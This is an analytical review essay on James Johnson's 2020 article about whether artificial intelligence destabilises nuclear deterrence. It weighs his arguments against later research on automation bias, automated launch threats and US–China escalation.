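# James Johnson's "Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Warfare: A Perfect Storm of Instability?" (2020)

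## The debate by 2020 and the claim the article made

In *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Warfare: A Perfect Storm of Instability?*, James Johnson, a scholar of strategic studies, argues that artificial intelligence (AI) is unlikely to upset the nuclear balance alone, but could do so by strengthening other advanced weapons in a world where several nuclear powers are rivals. The article appeared in June 2020 in *The Washington Quarterly*, a journal of international affairs (volume 43, issue 2, pages 197–211). Johnson was then a postdoctoral fellow at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies in Monterey, California, working on emerging technology and the rivalry between the United States and China. Dublin City University, where Johnson later taught, offers a free copy of the accepted manuscript, which may differ in wording from the printed version.

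### Why deterrence depends on the second strike

Deterrence is the use of threats of retaliation to dissuade an opponent from attacking. Even a large arsenal does not deter an enemy that could destroy it in a single strike. Deterrence therefore depends on second-strike capability, the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate. The economist Thomas Schelling, whose work shaped the theory, recalled in the foreword to Colby and Gerson's *Strategic Stability* (2013) that it took twelve years for this to be understood. In 1957 the Gaither Committee, a panel advising the US government, identified the need for a retaliatory force that could visibly survive an attack, and found that the American force could not be counted on to survive one.

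Vulnerable weapons also give their owner a reason to fire first. Acton (2013), in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, traces the point to Schelling's 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict*, which described a "reciprocal fear of surprise attack". Suppose a government expects to lose ten cities if it fires first, because its strike would destroy most of the enemy's missiles, and a hundred if the enemy fires first. Waiting is better only if it thinks the chance of an enemy attack is below one in ten. If both arsenals could survive a first strike, the government would lose a hundred cities even if it fired first, so nothing short of certainty that the enemy would attack could justify firing. The enemy makes the same calculation, and each government knows the other is making it, so the pressure to fire first can build even if neither wants a war.

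Firing is the most extreme response a worried government can make. Acton arranges the alternatives by how long they take. A government can raise the alert level of its forces within hours or days, move existing weapons within months, or build new ones over years. In August 1978, after two Soviet missile submarines came unusually close to the East Coast, the United States raised the alert level at five bomber bases and then dispersed aircraft from them. Dispersal protects weapons, but it can look like preparation for an attack, and moving mobile forces out of their bases raises the chance of an accidental or unauthorised launch.

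Johnson defines strategic stability as a situation in which no country has an incentive to launch a nuclear first strike. Crisis stability is the part of it that concerns pressure to strike first during a confrontation. Johnson admits that strategic stability has no universally accepted definition, no settled list of causes and no agreed metrics, which Michael Gerson had conceded in almost the same words in the first chapter of Colby and Gerson. Some officials use the term to cover only incentives to fire first or to build up arsenals, others to mean the absence of any armed conflict between nuclear states, and others to mean a generally peaceful world. Acton complains that, as a result, people arguing over missile defence and precision weapons misunderstand one another.

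Johnson's narrow definition makes it possible to test the thesis by asking whether AI gives any government a stronger reason to fire first. The definition includes no way to measure the change, so Johnson can argue about whether AI strengthens or weakens that reason, but hardly about how much.

### The literature Johnson joined

The field was still small in December 2019, when Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green's *A Stable Nuclear Future?* called the subject understudied. They argued that governments are more likely to accept risky automation when they fear losing their second-strike capability, but they also expected well-designed automation to prevent accidents and give leaders more time in a crisis.

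The RAND Corporation, an American policy research organisation, held three workshops for AI and nuclear specialists in May and June 2017. In their report on the workshops, *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, Geist and Lohn (2018) concluded that the effect of AI depends at least as much on what adversaries believe it can do as on what it can actually do.

Johnson had also examined parts of the problem in separate papers. *The AI-cyber nexus* (2019) covered cyber operations against nuclear forces and the risk of inadvertent escalation, in which deliberate military action escalates a conflict without anyone intending it to. *Artificial Intelligence: A Threat to Strategic Stability* dealt with conventional weapons, using drone swarms and hypersonic missiles as its main cases. In *Delegating Strategic Decision-Making to Machines*, Johnson discussed software that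 advises commanders and warned that they might come to substitute its output for their own judgement. The *Washington Quarterly* article draws on all three lines of work. In the same month, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute published a much longer study of the same question, *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (2020).

Johnson's stated aim was to correct a popular misconception about military AI. Johnson sees a wide gap between what people expect or fear from the technology and what it can do, and blames much of that gap on science fiction, especially Skynet, the computer in the *Terminator* films that controls US nuclear weapons and starts a war to eliminate humanity. Johnson worries that such images crowd out a more useful discussion of how to weigh AI's military benefits against its risks to nuclear security.

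Lohn and Geist (2018) had already made this correction in *Will artificial intelligence undermine nuclear stability?*, writing that AI could make nuclear war more likely without ever controlling a nuclear weapon. The Arms Control Association's *‘Skynet’ Revisited* argues, less comfortingly, that American plans for automating nuclear command look nothing like Skynet but would still leave machines to do much of the judging of an enemy's moves and narrowing down of possible responses. Johnson's manuscript itself strays into science fiction in a paragraph, flagged as speculative, on how commanders might deter or manipulate a superintelligent machine.

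### AI as an amplifier

Johnson's alternative to the Skynet scenario starts from the premise that AI "does not exist in a vacuum". He writes that AI by itself is unlikely to be a strategic game-changer. It will more probably reinforce the destabilising effects of existing advanced conventional weapons, especially those suited to counterforce, meaning attacks on an opponent's nuclear weapons and the systems that support them. Fighting would speed up, and leaders would have less time to decide.

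Johnson's 2020 article uses the verb "reinforce" to describe AI's effect. The companion paper on conventional weapons uses "force multiplier", and his 2021 summary for the University of Aberdeen, *In the AI age, the world must work together*, uses "amplifier". All three terms express the same idea, but "multiplier" is the most exact because a multiplier needs something to multiply. For example, a country gains little from software that can find an enemy's launchers if it has no weapon that can reach them.

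Conventional counterforce weapons, such as hypersonic glide vehicles (very fast missiles that manoeuvre in flight), could destroy launchers or command posts without a nuclear warhead. Missile defences could shoot down any missiles the attacked state managed to fire back. Cyber weapons could disrupt nuclear command and control, which is the people, sensors, communications and procedures a state uses to manage its nuclear weapons and order their use. Anti-satellite weapons could disable the satellites that warn of an attack. Swarms of cheap drones could search for hidden launchers or overwhelm the air defences around them.

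According to Geist and Lohn, nuclear powers turned to submarines and mobile launchers because missiles had become accurate enough to threaten fixed silos. A truck carrying a nuclear missile has no concrete around it, and a conventional missile could wreck it. It is protected because the enemy does not know where it is, or finds out too late. An attacker has to spot the truck, tell it apart from decoys, follow it, pass its position to commanders and land a weapon before it drives off.

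Johnson describes how AI could help at each of these stages. Drones with automatic target recognition search for the launcher and track it. Other software looks for patterns in the sensor data. Within minutes a program drafts a flight plan for a hypersonic missile, a human approves it, and the missile corrects its own course if the target moves. The missile can now threaten nuclear forces that used to be safe because they could hide, even if it is no faster or more powerful than before.

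AI that improves one weapon can also make another more useful. If a state has fifty launchers, each carrying one missile, an attacker who can find and destroy ten of them still faces forty missiles, and a missile defence able to stop five hardly matters. If better search software lets the attacker destroy forty-five, only five missiles remain, and the same defence could in principle stop them all. Geist and Lohn think the use of conventional weapons for the attack makes things worse, because a government can threaten a conventional strike far more plausibly than a nuclear one. Its opponent may then feel that it must use its nuclear weapons or lose them.

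Experts disagreed about how much of this AI could do. At the second RAND workshop, a group made up largely of nuclear specialists thought AI could enable a state to track and target an opponent's retaliatory forces. Another group, which included a prominent expert on generating deceptive inputs for neural networks, disagreed, arguing that the owner of the launchers could fool the software. Horowitz and colleagues pointed out that a disarming strike needs real-time information on every target. Submarines are even harder to target. Johnson reports the objections that drones have too little battery power, that their sensors may not detect a deeply submerged vessel, and that the ocean is too large. Johnson and Krabill granted in *AI, Cyberspace, and Nuclear Weapons* (January 2020) that AI could not yet credibly threaten any state's second strike.

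Johnson replies, drawing heavily on the RAND study, that a government that thinks its launchers are exposed will act accordingly, whatever the engineers say. There is some evidence for this. In November 2015 Russian television showed, supposedly by accident, a design for Status-6, a nuclear-powered underwater drone that would carry a very large warhead to the American coast. Geist and Lohn read it as a product of Russian fears about American counterforce weapons and missile defences. So fear of losing the ability to strike back can change a country's arsenal. But AI was not the main source of that fear, and it was part of the remedy, because the drone would need some autonomy to get past American defences.

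This exposes a gap in the amplifier claim. Software that strengthens existing weapons can strengthen a retaliatory force as well as the weapons used to find and attack it, and participants in the first RAND workshop suggested that every destabilising technology has a stabilising counterpart. To show that the net effect is harmful, Johnson must also argue that attackers gain more than defenders, or that governments will believe they do. Johnson also accepts that warfare was getting faster, and nuclear and conventional forces more entangled, for reasons that would probably have existed without AI. If so, AI is responsible only for what it adds to these trends, which nobody in this debate had a way to measure.

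### The "perfect storm"

The phrase "perfect storm" appears only in the manuscript's title, so readers have to infer its meaning from the argument. The phrase usually means a disaster caused by several pressures combining, each of which would have done less damage alone. This fits the claim that AI does not act in isolation, as well as a later passage in which Johnson expects conditions among nuclear-armed states to combine with the properties of military AI and make miscalculation more likely.

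The article can be read as claiming that instability requires several conditions to coincide. That reading does not fit easily with the introduction, where Johnson calls the effects of military AI "inherently destabilizing". But an effect that depends on which weapons a state owns and whom it fears is not inherent in the software. The reading that requires several conditions is better supported than the introduction's, and easier to test, because the danger should shrink when one condition is missing.

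Johnson first sets out the features of AI that could weaken stability: machine speed, bias, vulnerability to cyber attack and non-human decision-making. He then argues that the growing number of nuclear-armed rivals and the different attitudes of the United States and China to the risk of escalation could make those features dangerous.

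## June 2020: four features of AI that could weaken stability

### Machine speed

Johnson begins with missile defence, autonomous weapons and cyberspace, where fast reactions matter most. He expects AI to speed up fighting in these areas until commanders can no longer follow it, let alone stop it. That would add to the pressure to use nuclear weapons before losing them, and might tempt a government to automate its retaliation. Like Horowitz and colleagues, Johnson expects the temptation to be greatest for states that doubt they could retaliate after a first strike, and he lists China, North Korea, Pakistan and perhaps Russia.

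Fear of losing its second strike led the Soviet Union to automate part of its nuclear command during the Cold War, long before modern AI. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) describe the system, called Dead Hand or Perimeter, in *Delegating Destruction*. Once switched on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and could not reach the leadership, it passed the authority to launch to a lower-level official in a protected bunker, who still had to give the final order. There is less evidence about the states on Johnson's list. China, the United States, Britain and France have made some form of public commitment to human control over nuclear weapons, while Russia has not. But Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, notes that there is no public knowledge of how any particular state uses AI in nuclear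 command.

Johnson's example of events moving too fast to control is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the US stock market lost about a trillion dollars within minutes. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, it began when a trader decided to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are bets on the future level of a share index. The trader used a program that sold at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. When other traders became more active, the program sold faster, even as prices fell. Its rule was far simpler than anything in machine learning, so the crash is good evidence about high-speed automation but not about AI in particular.

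At 2:45:28 that afternoon, the exchange's software stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that selling pressure then eased and prices began to recover, although the original program kept selling until 2:51. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, credited the pause with giving traders time to enter, change or cancel orders.

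Johnson observes that states have no higher authority to impose such a pause. The problem is larger than he suggests, because the pause worked by binding every trader at once. A government can build a pause into its own missile defences, but if its opponent does not do the same, the pause only slows its own response. A missile strike also cannot be reversed, whereas CME Group wanted uniform rules for cancelling trades made in obvious error.

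Targeting has become faster since 2020. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, describe the Maven Smart System, American software that combines sensor data and helps identify targets. Using it, twenty people in an army corps matched a targeting cell that had needed more than two thousand during the Iraq war. In the 2026 war against Iran, it reportedly gave commanders information in minutes that used to take hours or days. Commanders still made the decisions, so the pace has risen as Johnson predicted, but without the loss of control he feared. However, they may be checking less. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, warns against relying on AI assessments when nobody has adequately verified the underlying intelligence, and cites the 28 February strike on an elementary school in Minab, which killed more than 150 people.

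### Bias

Engineers build their own assumptions into software, and Johnson worries that commanders will see its output as confirmation of what they already believed. His example is VRYAN, a Soviet computer program for warning of an American first strike. Soviet officials fed it selected data that tended to support their belief in American aggressiveness, as Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) recount in *Out of the Loop*, an earlier version of their study. The resulting warnings deepened Soviet fears and contributed to the war scare of 1983, when Soviet nuclear forces went to higher readiness during a NATO exercise called Able Archer.

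VRYAN did not use machine learning. The case shows that a computer can make its users' own suspicions seem more credible. Johnson goes straight from VRYAN to a different fault, that machine-learning systems are black boxes, meaning people cannot trace how they reach a result. Soviet officials could have understood every line of VRYAN's code and still received the same warnings, because the problem was in the data.

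Machine learning can make such problems harder to notice. Lin points out that people can recognise a bad output only if they can check it against the truth, and there is little data on nuclear war to check against. The same techniques can remove errors where good data exist. Engineers have records of many missile launches, though hardly any of governments deciding to start a nuclear war. According to Agahi, the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing software in 2024 that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to filter out false missile tracks.

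Johnson concedes that AI could offset some human failings, such as groupthink, skewed judgement of risk and persistence with failing policies because of past investment. He later predicts that AI systems will show much the same cognitive biases as human foreign policymakers, which largely contradicts this concession. The two claims could both be true if they apply to different systems, but Johnson gives no example of software correcting a government's groupthink.

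### Vulnerability to cyber attack

Johnson acknowledges that AI can strengthen a military's computer security as well as weaken it. Defenders can use it to spot unusual behaviour on a network and find flaws in their own code, but it can also reduce the skill and labour attackers need for a long intrusion.

An intrusion can be dangerous even if it damages nothing. Johnson reports that Chinese analysts regard any penetration of China's nuclear command as highly escalatory, even if the intruder only wants to spy. A government that discovers an intruder may be unable to tell spying from preparation for an attack, and a government already worried about its second-strike capability is likely to assume that an attack is being prepared.

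Johnson's example is malware that infected cockpit systems at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada in 2011. Crews used these systems to fly Predator and Reaper drones, and analysts found the malware extremely hard to detect. But Johnson describes no use of AI in the episode and reports no loss of control over any aircraft. Drone cockpits also differ greatly from missile silos.

Johnson's forecast about skill and labour looks better in 2026 than his example does. In April, the AI company Anthropic restricted its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations so that they could secure their software, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), the research group Epoch AI found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but said it was unclear how much better the model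 was at finding them in practice.

In November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not novel, and that good security practice would prevent nearly all of them (CyberScoop, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, November 2026).

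States presumably guard their nuclear systems better than most companies guard theirs, so cheap, familiar attacks should threaten them least. There is no public evidence that an AI-assisted attack has reached nuclear weapons or their command systems, though a government that discovered one might well keep it secret. The nearest known case is the older Stuxnet, the American and Israeli cyber attack on Iran's nuclear facility at Natanz, which Schwartz and Horowitz cite as evidence that disconnecting a system from the internet does not make it safe.

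Wargames also provide some evidence of what people would do with a weakness in an enemy's nuclear command. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports on games played by military officers, officials and academics. Many of the players who could exploit such a weakness did so, and in one scenario between 11 and 21 percent of the groups able to exploit it launched a nuclear attack. Those figures come from Schwartz and Horowitz's summary and do not by themselves show how many groups would have launched without that ability.

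### Non-human decision-making

Software can make mistakes that a person would not. Johnson cites Arati Prabhakar, a former director of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, who showed how a machine-learning program had mistaken a baby holding a toothbrush for one holding a baseball bat. Johnson fears that such errors could appear in every copy of a system at once and repeat indefinitely, whereas people tend to make mistakes individually and seldom in the same way twice.

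The toothbrush example dates from 2016, and models have improved enormously since. In *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. The best five answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 86 percent when the researchers required consistent answers across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, so the toothbrush problem is rarer but still occurs.

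Kelly and colleagues built the test from questions that some model had already got wrong, so the scores probably understate everyday performance. The results also complicate Johnson's picture of identical errors. If a model fails on one attempt and succeeds on the next, a second attempt may expose the mistake, though it would not expose one that every copy makes every time.

Johnson is equally worried that software cannot understand context, but his example is, oddly, one of human inflexibility. In 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, a missile test at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California nearly ended in catastrophe because officers followed their instructions without asking whether the crisis had changed anything.

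Lin has a better example, from November 1979, when a training tape ended up in an operational American warning computer and caused a false alarm. Lin thinks an AI that combined all the warning sensors would almost certainly have mistaken the simulated attack for a real one. A realistic tape supplies all the data that a real attack would, so only someone who looked beyond the data could see the mistake.

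Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who dismissed a report of incoming American missiles in 1983, is the more famous example. But according to an article in War on the Rocks, he was suspicious because the report showed so few missiles and radar had not picked them up. Software could check both, if its designers had thought of them beforehand.

Johnson fears that people will not notice bad advice from a machine because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it. He cites a Tesla driver who hit a fire engine in 2018 with the car's autopilot on. Researchers have since tested this tendency in a military setting.

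Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to judge whether aircraft in pictures were friendly or hostile. Each person did ten rounds, with seven or ten seconds to answer and some features of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then gave advice that was randomly right or wrong, and the person could change their answer. People with the least background in AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20 percent of the time. The rate peaked at 25 percent among those with a moderate background and fell to 16 percent among those with the most, so a little knowledge of AI seems to make people trust it more. Because some of the advice was correct, these rates include justified as well as excessive reliance on AI.

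Kahn and colleagues separated the two. In 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. They counted only the easier trials, in which a careful look would settle the answer. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of trials, and the public in 9 percent. Counting only trials in which the AI was wrong, and adjusting for differences between the groups, the researchers estimated rates of 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public. Both groups rejected correct advice much more often, in about 45 percent of trials.

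Johnson's emphasis on too much trust therefore leaves out the more common error of too little trust, which can also kill. Kahn and colleagues write that when the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, the ship's combat system had correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected the result. Still, cadets who kept their first answer may simply have felt sure of it, and a picture test on students is weak evidence of how senior officers would behave during a nuclear alert. Earlier research that Kahn and colleagues cite also found more automation bias when the automation was consistently accurate, so people may well stop checking a model that is right 97 percent of the time.

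### Whether uncertainty makes an opponent cautious

Johnson acknowledges that AI's unpredictability could sometimes help stability. An opponent who does not know what an AI-equipped force will do may act more carefully, and a state might hand decisions to machines to create that effect. But he adds that the state would struggle to demonstrate such an arrangement before a crisis.

Schwartz and Horowitz tested something close to this. They asked people in Britain to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030. Respondents first read a warning from Vladimir Putin to NATO against using missiles or strike aircraft, which didn't mention nuclear weapons. They then read a version in which he threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO uses them. Some respondents read that Putin would make the final decision, while others read that Russian computers would launch automatically on detecting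 the NATO action.

The first experiment, in September 2023, involved 800 members of the public. Automation raised their estimates of the chance that Russia would carry out the threat by about 12 percentage points, and of the chance of a mistaken launch by about 13. Twenty percent strongly opposed defying Putin when the threat was automated, compared with 10.9 percent when it was not. In a second experiment, with about 1,060 people and milder wording, participants again found the automated threat more credible, but the difference in willingness to defy it was no longer statistically significant.

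In October 2024 the researchers tested both versions on 117 members of Parliament. The MPs thought a Russian nuclear strike was about equally likely in each, at 38.5 percent if Putin decided and 39.1 percent if a computer did, but they were about 9 percentage points less likely to support defying the automated threat. Schwartz and Horowitz write in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, their August 2026 article for a wider audience, that automated threats "were more credible". This is true of the public samples but not of the MPs.

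The MPs' answers fit Johnson's idea fairly well. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a machine was in charge, and so preferred to avoid the worst outcome. But they did not measure this uncertainty, and they offer a rival explanation that an MP who backed down could more easily justify it to voters by pointing to an unprecedented machine.

Even if Johnson is right about the caution, it would not necessarily bring stability. In this scenario the cautious governments are defending an ally, and the invader gains from automating its weapons, which gives other states a reason to do the same. Respondents also read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was on, so the experiment leaves out the difficulty of proving it. In a real crisis NATO might think the system was a bluff, and its aircraft would then trigger a launch that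 nobody had chosen at that moment.

### Weighing each use of AI separately

Lin maintains that nobody has seriously proposed letting a computer decide to launch nuclear weapons, although Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin's 2019 call for an American Dead Hand comes close. At the other extreme, nobody objects to an official in nuclear command using a word processor that completes sentences, though this is already a use of AI. Lin wants the debate to focus on the uses in between, such as predicting when a missile part will fail, planning a cruise missile's route or suggesting options to a commander.

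Lin considers a use of AI less risky if mistakes have small consequences, companies already do something similar, people have time to review the output, and there is a known truth to check it against. The risk is also lower if the rest of the system can work without the AI and an independent safeguard can limit the damage from a failure. Predictive maintenance does well on most of these tests, but advice on how to respond to an attack does badly because the stakes are enormous and nobody can look up the right answer. Lin does not combine the tests into a score, but they help show how much Johnson's general features matter in a particular system. Machine speed, for instance, is a serious problem when software picks targets during a battle but a minor one when planners have months to review its choices.

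Lin does not think that keeping a human "in the loop" is enough. If AI processes all the sensor data and then makes a recommendation, the leader has formal control but no independent information for judging that recommendation. A false warning is also much more dangerous for a state that plans to launch its silo-based missiles before incoming warheads can destroy them than for a state without such missiles.

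Lin's method, which tests a government's own systems, works for the risks that government creates for itself but does much less about an opponent's AI. Two of Lin's three dangerous scenarios need no AI in the threatened state's nuclear command. In one, an enemy uses AI to find the state's submarines. In the other, an AI attacks satellites that serve both its conventional and its nuclear forces. Lin sees little prospect of a treaty against such uses, because inspectors could not reliably verify what a computer was doing. In both scenarios AI strengthens other weapons, which is the main danger Johnson's article describes.

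## June 2020: rival nuclear powers and how the pressures combine

### Several nuclear rivals

Johnson's first condition is nuclear multipolarity, a world of several nuclear-armed states whose rivalries interact, rather than the two blocs of the Cold War. Nine nuclear-armed states form 36 pairs. Most of those pairs are not hostile, but a weapon that one government builds against a second can still alarm a third.

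Johnson expects states to respond to AI differently, and fears that some will lower their safety and testing standards to gain the advantage of moving first. He thinks the greatest present risk is that governments adopt unreliable AI too early and let it influence decisions about nuclear weapons. The only reason he gives why one state would be more reckless than another is doubt about the second strike. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, suggests another reason, which is that autocrats often distrust their own soldiers, and a machine is less likely to disobey a launch order or join a coup. But autocrats also like to make decisions themselves, which is a reason not to delegate any to a machine.

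The United States, at least, shows little sign of rushing to automate nuclear command. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) reports that nuclear uses of AI are "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which cares more about using AI for planning, intelligence analysis and office work. Some nuclear projects continue, such as using AI to protect command networks from hackers.

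Johnson also argues that one state's effort to protect its forces can look like a threat to another's. For example, a network of underwater sensors that warns a country's submarines of approaching hunters might also track the enemy's submarines. The enemy cannot easily tell which use the network's owner intends. Where rivals dispute the status quo, as in maritime Asia, Johnson expects them to assume the worst about each other's intentions.

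Johnson doubts, for the same reason, that better intelligence would calm anyone. It could do so, he writes, only if all sides had equal access to it, trusted its accuracy, and had benign intentions. These conditions are stricter than necessary. A government that can see its rival's bombers on the ground has less reason to fear an attack that night, even if the rival is hostile and has worse satellites.

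The nuclear setting has deteriorated since 2020. Perry World House, the University of Pennsylvania research centre that Horowitz directs, describes the main changes. In May 2025, India and Pakistan fought for several days, and Indian aircraft struck deep inside Pakistan. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. In May 2026, the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without an agreed document. China is still expanding its arsenal, for reasons that outsiders do not fully understand, and in July 2026 it conducted its third missile test in the Pacific since the 1980s.

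The end of New START is a good example of Johnson's first condition. Russia's war in Ukraine was one obstacle to extending the treaty, and another was American concern that China's build-up had made the US arsenal too small. The US rivalry with China thus helped to end an agreement with Russia. Perry World House does not list AI among the causes.

### American and Chinese views of escalation

The second condition is that the United States and China view the risk of escalation differently. Johnson writes that both rely on escalation dominance, the ability to prevail at each higher level of a conflict, so that the opponent gains nothing by escalating. Two opponents cannot both have this ability, and neither country's doctrine addresses how the other might respond to escalation.

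Chinese analysts tend to believe that China can keep a conventional war from turning nuclear, and they treat its pledge never to use nuclear weapons first as a firebreak between the two. They also believe that nobody could control a nuclear war once it had begun, and Chinese doctrine contains no plans for a limited one. American analysts worry more that a small conventional war could turn nuclear, but less about controlling it afterwards. Johnson concludes that Washington might overestimate the chance that China would use nuclear weapons and underestimate how heavily it would retaliate.

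Conventional operations could then cause a nuclear crisis that neither government wants. Chinese doctrine favours seizing the initiative early, and the United States would have a strong incentive to attack China's mobile missiles and their command systems, which probably serve both conventional and nuclear forces. Beijing could mistake such an attack for an attempt to disarm it or for the first step of a nuclear strike. China's pledge not to use nuclear weapons first would do little to reduce this danger because it restrains only China.

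Countries other than China also have shared command systems. According to the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate nuclear command and communications systems, and many non-nuclear networks feed into them or could. In some other nuclear-armed states, nuclear and non-nuclear systems are even less clearly separated. An attacker may therefore not know that it is damaging a nuclear system.

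Johnson adds that China fears its early-warning system would miss a disarming American strike, and so prioritizes avoiding missed attacks. Setting a given sensor to raise the alarm on weaker evidence makes it less likely to miss a real attack, but also causes more false alarms. AI might reduce both kinds of error at once, but only with good data on what an attack looks like.

Johnson is concerned about inadvertent escalation, which does not require an aggressive Chinese nuclear strategy. He states that the evidence does not suggest China intends to use nuclear missiles to achieve escalation dominance or to escalate deliberately. However, he relies largely on what Chinese analysts think, and China's leaders might see things differently in a crisis.

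AI hardly appears in this part of the article until the end, where Johnson points out that states have not agreed on thresholds for autonomous weapons. Shooting down a crewed aircraft is plainly a serious act, but it is less clear how a government should respond if it loses a drone, or if its own drone crosses a threshold without orders.

Johnson's example is the American underwater drone that China seized in 2016. China said the drone was a hazard to navigation. The United States called the seizure unlawful and described the drone as a "sovereign immune vessel", meaning no other state had the right to take it. China returned it after several days of argument.

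Johnson takes the episode as a warning about ambiguous new technology in disputed waters. It shows two nuclear powers disagreeing about what they are allowed to do to an uncrewed vessel, but it ended peacefully, and the dispute was about a human decision to seize the drone, not about anything its software did. The absence of a crew may even have helped, because although an uncrewed vessel is easier to seize, the matter is also easier to settle without prisoners or dead sailors.

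### How the pressures combine

Johnson expects the two conditions and the features of military AI to make each other worse. A government that fears losing its ability to strike back after a nuclear attack rushes to adopt AI. Its new systems are fast, prone to strange errors and hard for outsiders to understand. Rivals who see these systems fear for their own forces and rush to adopt AI too. If one of these systems then makes a mistake in a crisis, the other side has little time to check what happened and no shared rule for judging how serious it is, and it tends to assume the worst.

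Some invented numbers can illustrate this claim. Suppose a certain kind of crisis has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending in nuclear war. AI alone would raise this to 1.1 in 1,000, and the two conditions alone would raise it to 2 in 1,000. If the effects only added up, AI and the conditions together would raise it to 2.1 in 1,000. If the actual risk were 5 in 1,000, the remaining 2.9 would come from the interaction between AI and the conditions.

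With these numbers, two of Johnson's statements that seem to conflict could both be true. AI would be "inherently destabilizing" because it adds a little danger under any conditions, but it would change little "in isolation". The 2.9 would represent the perfect storm. But the article never distinguishes these quantities, and its repeated use of "inherently" suggests that AI alone has a larger effect than its thesis allows.

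More seriously, Johnson gives no evidence that the combination is worse than the sum of its parts. He would need to compare the effects of AI with and without the two conditions, and none of his examples allows this. The flash crash had nothing to do with nuclear rivalry. Nobody has shown that the 2016 drone's software affected the dispute. The biased Soviet warning program and the missile test at Vandenberg date from the Cold War, when there were two main nuclear rivals. If anything, those two cases suggest that bad software and rigid procedures can be dangerous without multipolarity.

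Johnson does not estimate how much AI adds to existing dangers, so a reader who accepts his whole argument still cannot tell whether AI accounts for most of the growing danger or very little of it.

### Reasons to expect more caution

Horowitz thinks many predictions of disaster assume governments will be careless with the weapons they guard most closely. Militaries want their weapons to work and to remain under their control, and leaders do not want to limit their own options in a nuclear crisis. The American military is already adopting AI more slowly because it is hard to prove that AI is reliable. Horowitz admits that Russia is "a large caveat" because of its interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons.

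He also argues that faster software could give leaders more time to decide rather than less. Suppose a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive and officers need ten of them to confirm the launch. Software that confirms it in two minutes leaves the president 28 minutes to decide instead of 20, which gives more time to discover that a warning is false. The benefit depends on how leaders use the extra time, since a government that expects to lose its missiles might use it to launch them.

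Horowitz still doubts that good software would let an attacker catch every mobile launcher at once, or that it would make submarines easy to follow. British and Chinese submarines have to pass through known chokepoints, but even there an attacker would need so many sensors that batteries and electronics would have to improve along with AI.

Horowitz accepts that the danger would grow if AI and these related technologies advanced faster than most experts assume. He cites a 2017 survey in which the average AI researcher expected it to take about 45 years for AI to conduct mathematical research itself, but it took less than ten. His doubts about the software are less convincing than they once were, but much of his case rests on physical limits that better algorithms do not remove, such as a drone's battery life and the difficulty of sending radio signals through seawater.

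The most original part of Horowitz's article is a model of how trust in a technology changes over time. At first people expect too much of it and stop looking for errors. In 2003, for instance, American Patriot missile crews relied on a system that misidentified friendly aircraft as enemies, with fatal results. After some disappointments people trust the technology too little, even though it has improved. In the American Civil War, for example, Union generals preferred muzzle-loading rifles to the better breech-loading ones available. With experience, people's trust eventually matches how well the technology performs.

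Horowitz considers the first period the most dangerous for nuclear stability. The second is also risky, because officers might ignore software that correctly identifies a false alarm. On this account, whether Johnson is right could depend on the use of AI and the decade. Horowitz concedes that there is not yet enough evidence for even a weak empirical claim about AI's overall effect.

The model is less reassuring when there are several nuclear powers, because they will not all learn at the same rate, and one overconfident government can start a crisis with several careful ones. Frequent new versions of the software are also a problem, because officers who have learned when to trust one version may have to start again with the next.

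Horowitz's main conclusion, which he and his co-authors had also reached in 2019, is that governments unsure of their second-strike capability will take more risks with automation. The United States, by contrast, is secure enough to keep its nuclear procedures old-fashioned. Johnson also expects less secure states to automate first, so Horowitz, his supposed critic, agrees with him on this point.

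Horowitz mostly treats this confidence as something a state has before AI plays any role. Johnson argues that AI can take it away by helping an enemy find the state's launchers, or by making the state believe that the enemy can. A cautious government may then become reckless. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on whether mobile missiles and submarines can stay hidden, and whether their owners think they can.

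In 2020 Johnson listed China among the less secure states and described its nuclear deterrent as relatively small. If its build-up has made China surer that it could retaliate, then by both authors' reasoning it should now be less tempted to automate. But the build-up has also made the United States less comfortable with its own arsenal, so one state's gain in security may reduce another's.

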